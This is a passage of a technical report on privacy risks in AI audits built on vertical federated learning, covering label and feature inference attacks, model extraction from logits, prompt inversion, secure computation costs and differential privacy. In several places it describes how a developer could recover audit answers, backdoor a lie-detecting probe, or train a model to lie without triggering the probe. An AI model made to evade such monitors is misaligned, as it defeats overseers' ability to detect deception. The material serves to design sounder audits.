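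They also show that a dishonest feature party can swap encrypted gradients between rows, without decrypting them, so that the joint model learns to misclassify inputs carrying a chosen mark. In some tests this worked on over 90% of marked inputs, and the attacker needed to know only a few examples of the class it wanted the model to predict. A developer might use the same method in design A to make a probe classify lies containing a certain phrase as honest.

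### Do the attacks work only on easy labels?

Two papers from March 2026 disagree about how serious label inference is. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that much of the success of attacks that use bottom models comes from test data in which examples with the same label are already similar. Images of the same handwritten digit look alike, for example, so a bottom model that has learned only to recognise shapes will seem to have learned the labels.

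To test this, they kept the images and changed the labels to follow the visible categories less closely. In one new task, the label was whether a digit was odd or even. The passive attack's score fell from 93.9% on the original task to 18.7% on this one.

The drop comes mostly from how the researchers calculated the score. A random guess is right 10% of the time with ten digits but 50% of the time with two classes. To put both tasks on the same scale, they divided accuracy on the odd-or-even task by five, so a perfect attack would score only 20%. A score of 18.7% means the attack got about 93% of the labels right. The attack still worked, although that accuracy is less impressive with two classes than with ten.

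Other results support the argument better. On photographs of house numbers, the accuracy of an attack that groups similar embeddings fell from 20.5% to 9.6%, slightly worse than guessing, though the attack was already weak.

The proposed defence is to move the cut layer closer to the data, which leaves fewer layers in the bottom model and more in the top model. Moving it by three layers reduced the passive attack's accuracy from 52.8% to 26.5% on CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs, without making the joint model less accurate. On handwritten digits, the attack's accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 93.9%. Embeddings from earlier layers also keep more of the feature party's private data, so in an audit this defence would protect the auditor's answers but expose more of the developer's data.

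Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LEA*, present an attack that needs no labelled examples. It works as follows:

1. The attacker sorts its own data into as many groups as there are labels.
2. It lists the possible ways of matching labels to groups. With two groups, there are only two.
3. For each possibility, it trains a copy of its model for one round and records the gradient.
4. It compares these gradients with the one from the first round of real training, and keeps the possibility that matches best.

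Testing all 3,628,800 possible matches for ten labels would have taken about three years. Handling the labels two at a time reduced the number of copies to 190 and the time to 82 minutes. On handwritten digits with a split network, the attack recovered 98.3% of the labels with three digits and 82.8% with ten. Adding noise to the gradients or compressing them did little to stop the attack.

The attack's accuracy depends on how well the groups match the labels. On a set of credit records, an attacker with only one feature grouped 48.7% of the people correctly and got 50.8% of the labels right. With more features, accuracy rose to around 86% or higher, but about 91% of the people had the same label, so always guessing that label would have done about as well. The method also assumes the attacker knows the sign of the top model's starting weights, and the researchers made them all positive. Neural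 networks usually start with both positive and negative weights, so the attack may be less reliable in practice.

In both papers, an attack's success therefore depends on whether the labels follow visible patterns in the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the experiments, while Jiang and colleagues consider it normal, because nobody would invite a company into VFL unless its features helped to predict the labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that attacks which sort gradients into classes did badly even on handwritten digits. Jiang and colleagues use the gradient only for a much easier task, choosing between a few ways of naming groups they have already found. Neither paper tests the other's method, so it is unclear whether moving the cut layer would stop the new attack.

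Their disagreement has limited relevance to an audit. The labels most worth hiding are those the developer can't guess from the prompt and reply, such as unpublished laboratory results. Grouping similar replies would not recover these labels, but the sign and direction attacks would. Even if the auditor assigned labels by tossing a coin, the returned gradients would point one way for heads and the other way for tails. Liu, Xu and colleagues likewise found that their changes hardly affected the sign attack.

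### What a developer could do with the answers

A developer already has the prompts, so recovering the labels would give it the whole test to train its model on. In design A, it could teach the model to answer those particular prompts honestly, or adjust the model until the probe no longer recognised its lies. The next audit would show an improvement, even if the model lied to customers as often as before.

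A developer could recover only some of the labels and still have enough to train on. If an attack gets 80% of 1,000 labels right, the developer has 800 correct training examples, and the errors may not do much harm. The developer could also train on them without intending to cheat, because once the labelled prompts are in its records, an employee might add them to a training set without knowing where they came from.

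For many questions, though, secret labels protect very little. A developer that has seen a multiple-choice chemistry test can ask its own chemists for the answers.

### Leaving the model frozen

The auditor can avoid gradient attacks by sending no gradients, as in the simpler version of design A, which has no joint training. The developer sends its activations once, and the auditor trains the probe alone.

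This gives a stronger guarantee than adding noise. If the auditor chooses the prompts in advance and sends nothing back, the model's activations and replies depend on the prompts and the model, but not on anything the auditor has done with its labels. The developer could have produced the same activations and replies by running the prompts on its own. It can still guess labels from the replies, but taking part in the audit gives it no further clues, however many rounds of training the auditor carries out.

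Freezing the model doesn't have to make the probe worse, since Goyal and colleagues' probes recognised familiar kinds of lies well without any change to the language models.

The drawback is that the developer has to hand over activations that a trainable layer would have compressed. It could still compress them with a layer that stays fixed during the audit. The parties could choose the layer's weights at random or train the layer beforehand on practice prompts whose labels are public. The probe might be less accurate than one trained jointly with the layer, but the developer would receive no gradients from the secret labels.

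The auditor's follow-up questions can also give away its answers. If the auditor asks them only after replies it has labelled as lies, the developer can infer the labels. A fixed list of prompts avoids this, but it prevents the auditor from following up on odd replies, which is often how auditors find problems.

In design B, where several models answer the same prompts, the models are frozen, so the auditor has no gradients to return. Design C, which looks for misuse across several companies' user accounts, is harder to protect because its bottom models are meant to learn from confirmed cases. Each developer could instead train its bottom model on its own records and then freeze it, so that the label party trains only the top model, though the joint model might then catch less misuse. Even so, the system exists to warn developers about accounts, and each warning would reveal at least part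 of the answer.

### Scores and repeated audits

Even if the auditor sends no gradients, it has to report some result, and any score it calculates from the labels contains information about them. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single score can reveal all the labels in a test. The attack works only if the score is the log-loss (also called cross-entropy loss) and the attacker can choose its predictions freely and read the score to any number of digits.

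For example, a developer can work out the answers to three yes-or-no questions from the average loss by giving probabilities whose logits are 1, 2 and 4. If every answer were "no", the total loss would be about 7.458. Each "yes" lowers the total by that question's logit. Suppose the auditor reports an average loss of 0.819, which is a total of about 2.458. The difference is 5, and the only way to make 5 from these logits is 1 + 4, so the answers to the first and third questions must be "yes" and the answer to the second must be "no".

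Doubling the logit for each new question soon produces huge numbers, so this version wouldn't work for a test with 1,000 questions. Aggarwal and colleagues also give methods for limited precision and noisy scores. Noise doesn't reliably protect the answers, because the attacker can use larger logits to spread the possible totals further apart. With logits of 10, 20 and 40, the totals would differ by at least 10, so the attacker could still recover the answers if the error in the total were less than 5.

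Their follow-up, *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), extends this to many other loss functions and shows that a single score can be enough to recover the labels at any level of noise. Finding suitable predictions is computationally hard in general, but an attacker that has them can build them into an ordinary neural network with a small addition that is hard to detect.

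An auditor can make the secret answers much harder to learn by reporting accuracy instead of log-loss. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the number of correct answers can take only 1,001 values, so on average one score reveals at most as much information as the answers to about ten of the questions.

A developer can learn more of the answers each time the auditor reuses the test. Suppose a model gets 620 questions right, and the developer changes only its answer to question 17 before the next audit. If the score rises to 621, the new answer is correct, and if it falls to 619, the old one was. Checking every question this way would take 1,000 audits, although changing several answers at once can reduce the number. Few auditors would agree to so many, but an automated benchmark with unlimited submissions might allow it.

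A developer can also fit its model to a reused test without trying to recover any labels. If it submits ten versions and releases the one with the highest score, it will tend to choose a version that did well on those questions partly by chance. Rounding the scores and limiting attempts would reduce the problem. Writing new questions for each audit would also help, but it costs more.

The list of prompts that a model failed is the hardest result to withhold, because a developer usually needs such examples to fix a dangerous fault. But the examples reveal both the question and the auditor's verdict. The auditor can share some of the failed prompts and stop testing with them, and keep others secret to check whether the developer has fixed the underlying problem or only the examples it was given.

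## Can auditors or rivals learn about a developer's model and data?

Each developer also sends numbers to the auditor and rival developers, and those numbers may reveal things the developer wants to hide. In VFL, the usual attack targets a feature party's private data and is called feature inference. Design C, which combines records of user accounts, faces the same threat. In designs A and B, the auditor already knows the prompts because it wrote them, so the developer's main secret is the model that answers them.

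### Working back from a prediction

A label party can sometimes calculate a customer's private features from a prediction, its own features and the finished model's weights. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, assuming that everything exchanged during training and prediction stayed secret.

Suppose the shop and the bank use logistic regression to sort customers into c classes. The model computes a logit z for each class and converts the logits into probabilities v:

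vₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Taking logarithms gives

ln vₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term is the same for every class, so it disappears when the shop subtracts one class from another:

ln vₖ − ln vₖ₊₁ = zₖ − zₖ₊₁

With c classes, the shop gets c − 1 of these differences. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, and the shop knows the weights and its own features, so each difference gives it one equation for the bank's features. It can't get another equation, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the equations are independent and the bank has at most c − 1 features, the shop can solve for all of them.

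For example, suppose there are three classes and the bank has two features, u₁ and u₂. They contribute 4u₁ + u₂ to the first logit, 3u₁ − u₂ to the second and nothing to the third. For simplicity, the shop's own features contribute nothing. If the model's probabilities are 0.98189, 0.01798 and 0.00012, the differences between their logarithms are about 4 and 5, so

u₁ + 2u₂ = 4

3u₁ − u₂ = 5

Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 7u₁ = 14. The bank's secret values are therefore u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1.

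Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would turn the third into zero, which has no logarithm, so the shop would lose an equation. In Luo and colleagues' tests, rounding to one decimal place made this attack worse than random guessing, but rounding to three had little effect. Without rounding, a dataset with 11 classes gave the attacker ten equations and exact values for ten hidden features. Many uses of VFL, such as predicting whether a customer will buy, have only two classes and so give only one equation.

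Decision trees leak data in a different way. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a bank knows an applicant's age and income, and its partner knows the size of the applicant's deposits. The bank can use the age and income to rule out three of the tree's five paths, and the predicted class to rule out a fourth. The remaining path requires more than 5,000 in deposits, so the bank learns that the applicant has more than that amount.

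Neural networks are too complicated to solve this way, so the attacker collects many predictions and trains a second network to guess the missing features. The attacker feeds each guess into the joint model and adjusts the second network until the joint model's outputs match the real predictions. The same method works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, if the attacker first trains a neural network to imitate the forest. With 10% of the features hidden, the guesses fell on the correct side of more than 80% of the trees' branches in two datasets.

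The one detailed error figure that Luo and colleagues give for this attack is less impressive. With 40% of the features in a bank's marketing data hidden, the average squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random guesses. Random guesses are a weak baseline because their own spread adds to the error. The features ran from 0 to 1, and always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of roughly 0.16 to 0.18. The attack beat that mostly by exploiting correlations between the hidden features and the attacker's own. It improved as the attacker collected more predictions, and rounding hardly affected it.

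*Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) later cut the attack's error to as little as a third of its previous level and made the attack work without access to the model's weights. Encrypting the calculation doesn't prevent the attack, because the label party is supposed to receive the prediction.

### Noise that wears off

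One defence is to alter the probabilities before releasing them. In *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a trusted coordinator multiplies each probability by a random factor and subtracts a fixed constant. Larger probabilities get larger factors, so the order of the classes stays the same.

On handwritten digits, PRIVEE raised the attacker's average squared error from 0.06 to 19 without making the model less accurate. Ordinary differential-privacy noise raised it only to 0.9 and lowered accuracy by about 64 percentage points. However, an error of 19 probably means the attack used the altered scores as if they were real probabilities and produced absurd guesses.

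An attacker who knows how PRIVEE works can do much better. With ten classes and one of the settings Madabushi and colleagues tested, the factor for the highest probability always falls between about 5.3 and 5.8. After a single query, the attacker can add back the constant and divide by these two limits to narrow the original probability to a range about 9% wide.

Repeated queries weaken the protection further. Madabushi and colleagues give an example with two classes whose true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The attacker sends the same input three times and adds back the constant each time.

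| | True probability 0.2 | True probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible factors | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
| First query | 0.28 | 1.52 |
| Second query | 0.22 | 1.36 |
| Third query | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Smallest result divided by smallest factor | 0.22 | 0.907 |

The smallest result comes from the factor nearest its lower limit, so dividing by that limit gives a good estimate. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the attacker can also rescale the two estimates to about 0.195 and 0.805, which are very close to the true values.

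Without the rescaling, the expected error after T queries is proportional to 1/(T + 1), so the error after 99 queries is one twenty-fifth of the error after three. Averaging the results would also work, but more slowly. Madabushi and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations with up to 1,000 queries and recommend limiting how often anyone can repeat an input. The coordinator could also save its first answer to an input and return it each time, though an attacker might get around that by changing the input slightly.

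Auditors often have good reason to repeat a question, because a language model's answers vary. They also need the sizes of the probabilities that PRIVEE disguises, because knowing that a safe answer ranks above a dangerous one doesn't tell them whether the model gives the dangerous answer once in a hundred tries or once in a million.

### Rebuilding data from embeddings

Embeddings usually reveal more than predictions because they contain more numbers. In 2021, *CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues) showed that a server could rebuild private images from gradients averaged over large batches, partly because in VFL the server knows which rows are in each batch. The same year, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi introduced feature-space hijacking, in which a malicious label party retrains the victim's bottom model to make its embeddings readable:

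1. The attacker collects data similar to the victim's and trains two networks, an encoder that turns inputs into embeddings and a decoder that turns them back.
2. It trains a third network to tell the encoder's embeddings from the victim's.
3. It sends the victim gradients that make the victim's embeddings harder to tell from the encoder's, instead of gradients for the agreed task.
4. Once the two kinds of embedding look alike, the attacker uses its decoder on the victim's.

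The victim may be able to spot the false gradients, because in honest training, rows with the same label tend to get more similar gradients than rows with different labels. A victim can check for this pattern and stop if it is missing. *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) evades this check by using the true labels to compute the false gradients. On small colour photographs, with the attacker holding half of each picture, the older attack's error rose from 0.03 to between 0.13 and 0.18 when the victim used a detection method. URVFL's error was about 0.03 with or without detection.

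The two detection methods in that test rely on the victim knowing the labels or replacing them with random ones. A developer in an audit normally couldn't do either, so even the older attack might go unnoticed.

The attacks do worse on tables than on images. Yao and colleagues rescaled their tables so that always guessing a feature's average should give an error of about 1. URVFL had an error of 0.42 on credit records, which is a serious leak. On records from internet-connected devices, the best attack had an error of 1.33, so guessing the average would probably have been more accurate.

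An attacker can also follow the protocol honestly and rebuild the data from the embeddings it receives. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) used similar public data to train an imitation of the victim's bottom model and a decoder that turns the imitation's embeddings back into data. Another network pushed the imitation's embeddings to resemble the victim's. The attack rebuilt small colour photographs with an error below 0.025. Yao and colleagues got an error of 0.31 when they tested the same attack under different conditions, so its success depends heavily on the setting. In *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, Khan and Michalas (2025) note that passive attacks like this are harder to detect because the attacker does not interfere with training.

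Zhu and colleagues found that longer embeddings leak more and that adding layers to the bottom model reduces the leak. *CausShield* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that one attack could no longer recover any detail once the bottom model had 12 layers, even without a defence.

Another defence adds noise to the embeddings before they leave the feature party. *BVFLMSP* (2026) does this from the first round of training, because an attacker who sees clean embeddings early can use them to train a decoder. CausShield instead tries to remove information the joint task doesn't need. It makes altered copies of each picture, for example with a different background, and trains the bottom model to keep only what the copies have in common.

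On a set of photographs in 100 classes, the joint model was 62.2% accurate without a defence, 56.9% with CausShield and 38.8% with noise. But CausShield works only if someone can say in advance which details don't matter. That is easy when the task is to recognise a cat, but an auditor looking for unfamiliar faults may need the details that the developer's filter removes.

### Attacks on user records

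Design C is exposed to all these attacks because the developers send embeddings of real users' records. Most of the attacks need data similar to the victim's. Such data can be hard for a shop attacking a bank to find, but an AI developer already has records of what its own users ask, which are probably much like a rival's.

The shared accounts also help the attacker, because each developer already knows part of what the same person has done. On credit records, URVFL's error fell from 0.83 to 0.52 as the attacker's share of the features rose from 0% to 70%.

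If one of the developers acts as the label party, its own records are at risk too. In *Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning*, Liu et al. (2025) reconstructed most of the detail in a label party's images.

The final risk score is much safer to share than the embeddings. With two classes, misuse or no misuse, it gives an attacker only one equation per account, and an account's history contains far more than one unknown. A warning without a score reveals even less. But if the system recalculated scores every day with fresh noise, an attacker could gradually average out the noise on a dormant account, as with the repeated queries in PRIVEE.

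### When the secret is the model

Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, structure or behaviour from its outputs. It is harder in ordinary VFL than in an audit. Yao and colleagues assume that the label party can't query a bank's bottom model with inputs of its choice, because the bank would notice and refuse. In an audit, the developer agrees to answer prompts the auditor chooses.

Logits reveal part of a language model's structure because of the way its last layer works. The layer takes d activations, where d is the model's hidden width, and multiplies them by a matrix W to get a logit for every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary:

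z = Wh

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so the logits can't vary freely. In this toy model, the vocabulary has four tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Prompt 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 7 |

The third row is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two rows, because the model calculates all four logits from only two activations. An observer who collects enough rows can therefore work out that the hidden width is 2. The observer also learns most of the last layer, since in every row token 3's logit is the sum of token 1's and token 2's, and token 4's is twice token 1's minus token 2's. The rest, which is how the model itself arranges the two activations, stays hidden because many arrangements would give the same logits.

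In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent less than $20 on queries to recover the last layers of two small OpenAI models, up to an unknown linear transformation. They found that the models had hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that its last layer would cost less than $2,000 to recover. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One defence the paper suggests is to block requests that both adjust a token's logit and ask for probabilities.

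An auditor with full logits wouldn't need to get around such limits. A model produces a set of logits for every token it writes, so a few long replies could provide the several thousand rows needed for a large model. Giving the auditor probabilities instead wouldn't prevent this, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, as in Luo and colleagues' derivation.

A small part of the model does leak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 10,000, the last layer has a billion weights, or 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. A rival would learn something about the model's size but couldn't run the model.

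The auditor can avoid the problem in design B by asking for the probabilities of only a few fixed answers. If every prompt is a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the results can vary in at most four independent ways, whatever the model's width.

The developer can also extract information from the auditor. In the joint version of design A, every gradient the auditor returns is a multiple of the probe's weights, so the developer would learn the exact direction of those weights and could train its model to lie without setting off the probe. Freezing the model prevents this too.

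### Recovering text from logits and activations

Outputs can also reveal hidden instructions that the developer has placed before the user's question. Commercial models often receive such instructions, which may describe their safeguards. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's next-token probabilities, and it recovered 27% of them exactly. An auditor with full logits might therefore learn instructions that the developer meant to withhold, although for many audits the developer ought to disclose them anyway.

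Activations can reveal the whole text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different texts almost always produce different activations. They also recover the text one token at a time by running the model on each candidate for the next token and keeping the one whose activations match. This requires the model's weights, so an auditor who receives only a closed model's activations can't do it.

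The method matters most when someone uses activations to hide text. An auditor might hide its questions this way, as Hashimoto and colleagues hid images, but if the activations came from an open-weight model, the developers could download the same model and recover the questions. In design C, a developer that used an open-weight model's activations to summarise conversations could expose its users' messages in the same way.

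### Copying a model from its answers

Someone who can't get a model's weights can still imitate its behaviour through distillation, which means training another model, the student, to reproduce the original's outputs. Written answers are enough, but the student learns more per example from probabilities, because they also show how likely every alternative was under the original model.

The copy is rarely exact. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* notes that most attackers aim for a model that gives similar predictions. But an imperfect copy can still be dangerous. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) warns that an attacker can develop attacks on the copy and then use them on the original. The survey also notes that adding noise to the answers is not a reliable defence, because an attacker can learn how the noise changes them and undo the effect.

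An ordinary audit probably produces too few answers for general distillation. Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on about 5,000 transcripts per model. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 3,000 times as many, in three Chinese companies' campaigns to copy its Claude models. But if the auditor tests a version without safeguards, a few thousand expert questions could produce unusually valuable answers that no customer can buy. The developer therefore has more reason to worry about who keeps those answers than about the number of queries.

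Rivals wouldn't normally see the answers, since design B sends them only to the auditor. A rival would have to steal them, persuade the auditor to share them, or hire someone who had read them.

### What each output reveals

Developers can limit these risks by choosing what to send for each prompt.

| Output | What it can reveal about the model | What it can reveal about the input |
|---|---|---|
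| Pass or fail | Weak points; with enough prompts, which training run the model came from | Very little |
| Probabilities of a few fixed answers | How confident the model is; some help with copying | A few equations about hidden features |
| Full logits | Hidden width; most of the last layer; much more help with copying | Hidden instructions, in some cases |
| Activations | Hidden width, directly; how the model represents the text internally | The full text, to anyone with the weights |

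Each row generally reveals more than the one above it, but the amount of data also matters. Pass marks on thousands of prompts may reveal more to a rival than the activations for a single prompt. Combining outputs also reveals more, since an auditor with both the final activations and the logits could solve z = Wh exactly for W, the last layer's weights.

A developer that provides full logits but withholds the final activations protects very little. Once an observer has identified the subspace that the logits lie in, it can calculate the final activations up to an unknown linear transformation. A linear probe can be trained without knowledge of that transformation, because it learns its own weights for whatever numbers it receives.

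Design B usually needs only pass marks or the probabilities of a few answers. Design A needs activations, but the fixed random layer that protects the auditor's labels would also help to protect the model if the developer kept the layer's weights secret. If the layer compresses 8,000 activations to 500 numbers, the auditor can't work out the model's width from how many numbers it receives, and has much less to copy from. However, the developer could choose weights that hide signs of lying. To prevent that, the developer could commit to the weights before it sees the prompts, or let the auditor help choose the random numbers, though the auditor would then know more about how the activations were compressed.

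## What do encryption, noise and secure hardware protect, and at what cost?

A developer can reduce leaks by sending fewer numbers, but an audit always needs some. Cryptography, random noise and secure hardware can stop the other parties from reading those numbers while still letting the audit compute a result from them. The computing required varies enormously. Adding up hidden failure counts takes almost none, while running a very large model on an encrypted question could take minutes to most of a day per token.

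### Adding up hidden counts

Suppose three developers count their models' failures on the same 1,000 prompts and get 50, 70 and 30. The auditor needs only the total. Each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its count, and the other subtracts it from its own. The arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, so 9,999 plus 1 gives 0, and every masked count is between 0 and 9,999.

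| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 70 | 30 | 150 |
| Mask shared by 1 and 2 | +4,210 | −4,210 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by 1 and 3 | +7,385 | | −7,385 | 0 |
| Mask shared by 2 and 3 | | +1,960 | −1,960 | 0 |
| Number sent | 1,645 | 7,820 | 685 | 10,150, which wraps to 150 |

Cryptographers call this secure aggregation. The number a developer sends is equally likely to be anything in the range, whatever its real count, so the auditor learns only the total. But if two developers share their counts and see the total, they can subtract to find the third's count. And if a developer drops out after the others have sent their numbers, the masks no longer cancel.

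*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an alternative without pairs of masks. Each participant splits its numbers into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and combining the two sums gives the total. This protects the participants as long as the servers don't collude.

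A total of 150 failures doesn't show how much the failures overlap. To measure the overlap, the developers could score each prompt 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and mask each score separately. The auditor could then add the masked scores for each prompt to learn how many models failed on it, and count the prompts on which all three failed. However, it would also learn which prompts those were, and whenever the sum was 0 or 3, it would know every model's result.

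Masks also prevent some checks for cheating. Biswas and colleagues' defence against dishonest auditors compares each auditor's latest counts with its earlier ones, which is impossible if masks hide the counts.

### Multiplying hidden numbers

Secure multi-party computation lets the parties count shared failures without listing the prompts. Each model's mark on a prompt is 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the product of the marks is 1 only if every model fails, and adding up these products gives the count. The parties can multiply the marks while keeping them hidden by using secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking shares that add up to it.

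Suppose models 1 and 2 both fail on a prompt, so their marks, x and y, are both 1. In this toy version, only the last digit of any result counts. Developer 1 splits x into the shares 4, 9 and 8, which add up to 21, so the last digit is 1. Developer 2 splits y into 6, 2 and 3, which add up to 11, so the last digit is also 1. Each of three servers gets two of the three shares of each mark. The missing share could be any digit, so no server can tell whether a mark is 0 or 1.

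Multiplying (4 + 9 + 8) by (6 + 2 + 3) involves nine small products, and each server can calculate three of them.

| Server | Shares of x | Shares of y | Sum of its three products | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 9 | 6 and 2 | 4×6 + 4×2 + 9×6 = 86 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 and 8 | 2 and 3 | 9×2 + 9×3 + 8×2 = 61 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 and 4 | 3 and 6 | 8×3 + 8×6 + 4×3 = 84 | 4 |

The last digits add up to 11, which wraps around to 1, the correct product, so they are shares of that product. The servers hide these shares with masks that cancel out, then exchange copies so that each server again holds two of the three. They can now multiply the result by model 3's mark in the same way. After doing this for every prompt, they add up the products and reveal only the total number of shared failures. A real system wraps at a much larger number than 10 so that the total fits.

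Servers can add shares without communicating, but they must exchange messages for every multiplication. Three models and 1,000 prompts require only 2,000 multiplications. The work increases with the size of the calculation and the number of parties. When Seo and colleagues ran a small neural network this way, it took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 268 with five, excluding network delays.

### Training a probe on hidden activations

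Secret sharing could also protect both sides in design A, in which the auditor trains a probe on one model's activations. Jin and colleagues built a VFL system with the parts this would need. Each feature party runs its frozen bottom model locally, without encryption, then sends shares of the embeddings to three servers, and the label party sends them shares of the labels. The servers train the top model on the shares, add noise and reveal only the finished model.

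In an audit, the developer would receive no gradients and the auditor would never see the activations. This protection would hold only if the servers followed the protocol and no two of them colluded, so independent organisations would have to run them.

On a laptop with a simulated local network, each batch of 128 small photographs took 14.6 seconds and 454 megabytes of communication. If the probe were about the same size as Jin and colleagues' top model, one pass through 5,000 transcripts would take about ten minutes at that speed. Training the bottom models as well increased this to 133 seconds and 6.2 gigabytes per batch, and usually improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. An audit already requires freezing the developer's model, which also makes the protocol much faster and greatly reduces communication.

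### Running the whole model on hidden questions

So far the developers still read the questions, because these methods protect only numbers the models have already produced. To hide the questions too, someone has to run the language model itself on data nobody else can read.

*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to do this with homomorphic encryption. The auditor can encrypt the questions and have the developer run the model on them, or the developer can encrypt the model and have the auditor run it. In the second case, only the developer can decrypt the output, so it would see the answers and could often guess the questions. Encrypting the questions suits an audit better, though the developer then has to do the heavy computation.

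Ren and colleagues cut time and memory use by up to 97% by encrypting only the most important parts of a neural network. But the user receives the remaining weights unencrypted, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept.

Homomorphic encryption is slow partly because it can only add and multiply. Language models also use exponentials, division and square roots, so programmers approximate these with polynomials that have many terms. An encrypted number can also be multiplied only a limited number of times before it needs a slow refresh, called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (2025) reports 5,890 bootstraps for a single 128-token prompt on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B.

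On one Nvidia B200 chip, reading that prompt took 0.02 seconds without encryption and 241 seconds with it, about 12,000 times as long. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer software took 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, an older chip, and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. Themis, an open-source system by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), took 366.4 seconds on one H100. These times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took just under 100 seconds per token to write the answer.

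Secure multi-party computation is also slow on language models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems of both kinds and estimates the resources four of them would need with larger models.

| System | Time per token, 7–13 billion weights | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
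| SIGMA: two parties and a helper, without preparation time | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| PUMA: three servers | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee: two parties, with some homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, 32 queries at once | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
| NEXUS: one query at a time | 28 minutes (estimated) | 4 hours | 23 hours |

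The rows don't give a fair ranking, because the systems rest on different assumptions. Das and colleagues found only one directly comparable pair among all 62 systems. PUMA's figure, for instance, leaves out the time to read the prompt, and *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token for the same system.

With PUMA, answering 1,000 questions with 200 tokens each would take more than a year on one set of servers, even for a model with only 7 billion weights. Multiple-choice questions take far less time because each answer needs only one token. SIGMA could in theory run 1,000 of them on a model with 405 billion weights in four and a half days, but the helper would first have to prepare 4.9 terabytes of one-time keys for each question. Sending the keys for all 1,000 questions over a 9.4-gigabit link, the speed Das and colleagues use in their example, would take about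 seven weeks.

Frontier models are probably larger still. Das and colleagues put the largest public models at around a trillion weights by 2025, while the largest ordinary model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion, a record set in 2024. The two larger exceptions were a 16.4-billion-weight model that uses only part of its network for each token and a 70-billion-weight model with partial encryption.

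Even full protection leaves some things visible, usually including the length of the prompt and the model's architecture. Of the 62 systems, 55 also rely on every party following the protocol, which a company under audit might not do.

Encrypting the auditor's queries creates two further problems. The developer can't read the queries, so it can't check that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits. It can also easily recognise a test, because no ordinary customer would wait minutes for each word. A dishonest developer could therefore send every encrypted query to a more cautious model without reading any of them.

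### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects the published result by adding random noise to it. Smaller values of a parameter, ε, give more privacy. Changing any one row of the data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1.

Suppose the auditor publishes the number of prompts a model failed. Changing the result on one prompt changes this count by at most 1. The auditor can add noise from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of noise n is proportional to e^(−|n|/b). A shift of 1 in the true count then changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so b has to be 1/ε. The spread of the noise is

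standard deviation = √2 × b = √2/ε

With ε = 1, this is about 1.4, so a true count of 100 will usually come out between about 97 and 103.

But if the auditor reuses the same prompts on 100 versions of the model and publishes a count for each, one prompt can affect all 100 counts. The probability factors multiply, so splitting the same total budget evenly gives each count an ε of only 0.01. Each count's standard deviation rises to about 141, which is more than a true count of 100.

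Gaussian noise does better if the parties accept a small chance, δ, that the guarantee fails. For k counts, a standard formula gives

standard deviation = √k × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

With 100 counts, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 48, still nearly half the true count. The auditor could avoid the problem by using different prompts for each version, so that each prompt affects only one count.

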